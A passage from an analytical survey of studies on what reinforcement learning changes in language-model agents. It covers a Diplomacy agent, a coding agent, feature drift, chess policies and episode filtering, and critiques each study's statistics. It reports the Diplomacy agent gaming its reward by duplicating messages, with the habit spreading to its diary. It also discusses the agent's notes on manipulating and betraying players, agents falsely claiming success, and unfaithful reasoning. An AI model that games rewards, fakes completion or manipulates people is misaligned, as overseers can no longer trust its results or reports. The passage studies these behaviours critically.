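Yan and colleagues then gave a similar task to 32 people. Each participant judged five pairs of passages without a hypothesis and the same five pairs with one. The study covered 12 hypotheses from grouped features and six from summaries. All the published gains and losses imply that people were right 48% of the time without a hypothesis, which is no better than guessing. These are some of the results:

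| What supposedly changes during training | Source | Correct with the hypothesis | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims to "my territory" and "your domain" | Features | 100% | +52 |
| More hostility towards Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| More imperial role-play | Features | 83% | +35 |
| More ultimatums | Features | 80% | +32 |
| More formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% | −15 |
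| More use of foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Fewer struggles with the order tool | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Eight of the 18 hypotheses helped and ten did harm. Seven of the 12 from features helped, compared with one of the six from summaries. The study collected 277 answers, so there were only about eight for each hypothesis. Someone guessing eight times would be right at least six times 14% of the time, so the results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain.

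The hypothesis about foreign languages raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28. Yan and colleagues point out that several pairs contained no foreign text at all. That would explain why the hypothesis didn't help, but people who were guessing should still have been right about half the time. The drop to 20% may be chance, or people may have mistaken some other cue for the one they were looking for. A hypothesis that helped model judges did not necessarily help people.

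### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One feature marked messages that the agent had sent more than once. This is unsurprising because sending 50 messages earns as much as the main reward for capturing a supply centre. While examining the duplicates by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also started to duplicate entries in its diary, where it keeps notes for itself, although diary entries earn no reward. A simple text search confirmed both habits, and the corresponding features rose and fell closely together.

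They interpret this as reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend) that spread to a similar, unrewarded action. This is plausible because training on one state can change what a network does in others, as the research on policy churn showed, and sending a message and writing a diary entry involve similar text. But training might also have made the agent more repetitive in general. A developer could test this by retraining the agent without the reward for messages. If it still duplicated its diary entries, the message reward would not be the cause.

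The features also helped diagnose the run that failed to improve. A classifier using 20 features could tell the two runs apart fairly well from step 6, while their returns separated only at step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which marked the correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The agent learned to use this tool in the good run but not in the bad one.

That is a useful diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that features can predict failure. The researchers already knew which run had failed when they trained the classifier. With one run of each kind, any difference between the runs will separate them, whether or not it affects success. Once someone suspects the tool, counting calls to it would reveal the same problem without an autoencoder.

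### Turning the patterns into advice

If the patterns contribute to winning, an untrained agent should play better when told to follow them. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding descriptions of ten patterns, each with three examples, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model that played France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65.

The paper describes ten games in each condition and reports t = 2.91 and p = 0.006. If the published spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, the test statistic for n games per condition is

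t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √[(8.06² + 2.24²) / n]

This gives 2.06 for ten games and 2.91 for twenty. Either each condition had twenty games or the calculation used the wrong number of games. With ten games each, p would be just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the features. The control agent received no extra text, so any long set of strategic tips and sample messages might have helped. The paper attributes all ten patterns to grouped features, but two of them, hostility towards Germany and taking risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. The agent received all ten together, so we can't tell which ones made a difference.

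### Counting a coding agent's actions

Many changes in behaviour are easy to count once someone has decided what to look for. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with 8 billion weights on short Python problems. To compare its behaviour before and after training, they tested it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, with three attempts at each task. They made a similar comparison for another run, which trained the same starting model on freelance tasks instead.

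| Change per episode | Trained on Python problems | Trained on freelance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls | +31% | −8% |
| Tokens spent on thinking | +116% | −42% |
| Phrases that correct an earlier step | +81% | −59% |
| Pairs in which a model judge preferred the trained agent | 25 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The same training method thus made one agent explore more and the other work more briefly. Some of this contrast may come from the test tasks, which probably differed between the two comparisons. Before training, the agent corrected itself 0.63 times per episode in the first comparison and 19.7 times in the second.

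Raoof and colleagues link the extra exploration to the reward. On the Python problems, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and was hard to raise, which would favour an agent that works through problems more thoroughly. The agent kept doing more until about 80% of its training episodes ran out of time and the reward fell to 0.14. The version tested was from before this drop. This explanation fits the counts, but it rests on two runs with different problems. Three near-identical runs on the Python problems had average benchmark scores within about two points of each other, but the paper doesn't report whether their behaviour changed in the same way.

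The paper also shows why it is useful to count behaviours. According to the counts in its appendix, the agent trained on Python problems had longer episodes after training, with more thinking and more tool calls. The main text describes the same agent as having adopted a "compact explore, patch, and submit policy", which on its own would mislead a reader about the effect of training.

The agent also made 8.8 tool errors per episode after training, up from 5.9. Raoof and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the larger number of calls, and the figures support this. The agent received 24.6 tool replies per episode, up from 18.5. At the old error rate of 31.6%, the extra replies would add about 1.9 errors. The other 1.0 comes from the error rate rising to 35.8%.

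They also argue that the agent had not learned to cheat, because calls declaring a task complete rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all calls. This is unconvincing on its own, since an agent that had learned to give up early and claim success might show the same rise. Better evidence is that 18 tasks went from failure to success after training, while only one went from success to failure.

The model judge, GPT-5, preferred the trained agent in both runs, although the two agents' behaviour had changed in opposite directions. Both preferences may have been justified. But one published verdict refers to "the post-RL trace", so the judge apparently had information identifying the trained agent's transcript, which could have influenced its choice.

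### Tracking features inside the model

Labels borrowed from another model describe only what the agent writes. To study changes inside the agent, researchers have to train an autoencoder on the agent's own activity. But if they train a separate one for each checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training), the numbering of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 might stand for royal titles in one checkpoint and line breaks in the next.

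Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one autoencoder on activity from the original model and all the checkpoints together. They then define the drift of feature f as

Δ_f = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation in the original model)

Researchers measured drift in a model with 1.5 billion weights at 13 checkpoints as it learned to solve mathematical problems. They measured it at the last token of each problem, just before the model begins its answer. The largest drift they found was about 0.06, which is the drift when the average rises from 0.02 to 0.08.

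Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in layers near the output. Du and colleagues interpreted the features by looking at where each one became active in the model's answers. Features that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and the start of paragraphs or steps. Features that grew weaker were more often related to the content of the problem, such as units and the things it mentioned.

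These changes in format explain much of the early improvement in the model's score. The grader accepted an answer only if the model put it inside a required marker. During training, use of the marker rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share of answers that were both correct and marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

To test whether the features cause this change, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's internal activity. At the best intervention strength, 19.2% of the model's answers were correct and properly marked, and it used the marker 60.0% of the time. Random directions had no comparable effect. These results are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation with the training step. However, the figures amount to slightly more than the entire gain from training, whereas the recovered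 share given in the abstract is about 80%.

Training for 2,000 more steps raised accuracy in mathematics, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal sharply reduced accuracy. Adding those features to the original model recovered little of the gain, although the same kind of intervention had worked for format.

### Which moves gain probability

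Chess lets researchers measure a language model's policy directly, because each position has a short list of legal moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human games, then on examples of written reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reasoning consists entirely of possible move sequences.

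The model may choose a different move after a different line of reasoning. Shen and colleagues therefore sampled 128 lines of reasoning for each position and averaged the resulting probabilities:

π(a | s) ≈ (1/128) × Σ π(a | s, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is one sampled line of reasoning. If a move has a probability of 0.9 after half of the lines and 0.1 after the rest, its overall probability is 0.5.

They used these probabilities to test the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens a policy, meaning that it makes likely moves more likely:

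π_after(a | s) ∝ π_before(a | s)^α, with α greater than 1

Suppose three moves start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Sharpening with α = 2 changes these to about 0.71, 0.29 and 0.001. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can't make the third move the most likely. In a model with 50 million weights, the best overall value of α after 750 training steps was 1.35. By the paper's measure, sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the policies.

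Shen and colleagues sorted the policy changes by what happened to the correct move, because a measure of total change doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 0.05 into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Someone who looked only at the rising score would miss these mistakes. The analysis covers a single model, so the balance between these kinds of change may differ in others.

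These results seem to conflict with another finding by Du and colleagues. They took 29 mathematical problems that a model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once, which they take as evidence that training mainly brings out abilities the model already has. But a chess move with a probability of 0.02 would also turn up at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time. Whether such a move counts as an existing ability or a discovery depends largely on how many attempts are allowed. The rise in probability is what matters to someone who wants to know how the agent usually behaves.

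### Tracing changes to training episodes

None of these comparisons identifies which training episodes produced a change. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each episode by the inner product of two gradients, much as Hu and colleagues did for smaller agents. The target is how well the model predicts solutions that people prefer. They discard episodes with negative scores and weight the rest in proportion to their scores. For example, if three episodes score 3, 1 and −2, they drop the third and weight the others 1.5 and 0.5.

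In tests with five models on mathematics, physics and questions about everyday life, the filter significantly outperformed the comparison methods in 36 of 45 settings. One model with a billion weights answered 46.1% of school mathematics questions correctly, up from 40.3% with ordinary PPO. Discarding half the episodes at random worked less well, so the scores contain useful information. But the filter also uses human solutions that ordinary PPO doesn't use at this stage, which may account for part of the gain.

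For a behaviour such as duplicate diary entries, the target would have to be the probability of writing a duplicate entry. The episodes with the highest scores could then show whether the behaviour came from games with many duplicate messages. Shu and colleagues did not try such a target. In earlier tests on simulated robots, scores of this kind agreed only weakly with the results of retraining.

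They also used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning in episodes with correct answers as sound or as one of three kinds they call unfaithful: flawed steps that happen to lead to the right answer, nonsense, and skipped steps. They checked 100 episodes by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them. Unfaithful reasoning was more common in episodes with negative scores.

These categories describe the quality of the text, whereas faithfulness usually means that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may skip steps yet write down exactly what led to its answer, or it may write a flawless argument for an answer it had already reached. Shu and colleagues checked wrong answers differently, by having GPT-4o follow the written steps to see whether they led to the model's answer. A mismatch shows that the text doesn't account for the answer, but even when the steps do lead to the answer,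 the model may have reached it another way.

The Diplomacy transcripts raise the same problem, since they include the agent's private reasoning and its diary. One group of features marks passages in which the agent reflects on how it manipulates other players. The agent may have learned to write such passages because they appeared in games that went well, though readers could easily take them as evidence that it planned its betrayals. To check, a researcher could delete or rewrite a diary entry before the agent gives its orders and see whether it still attacks.
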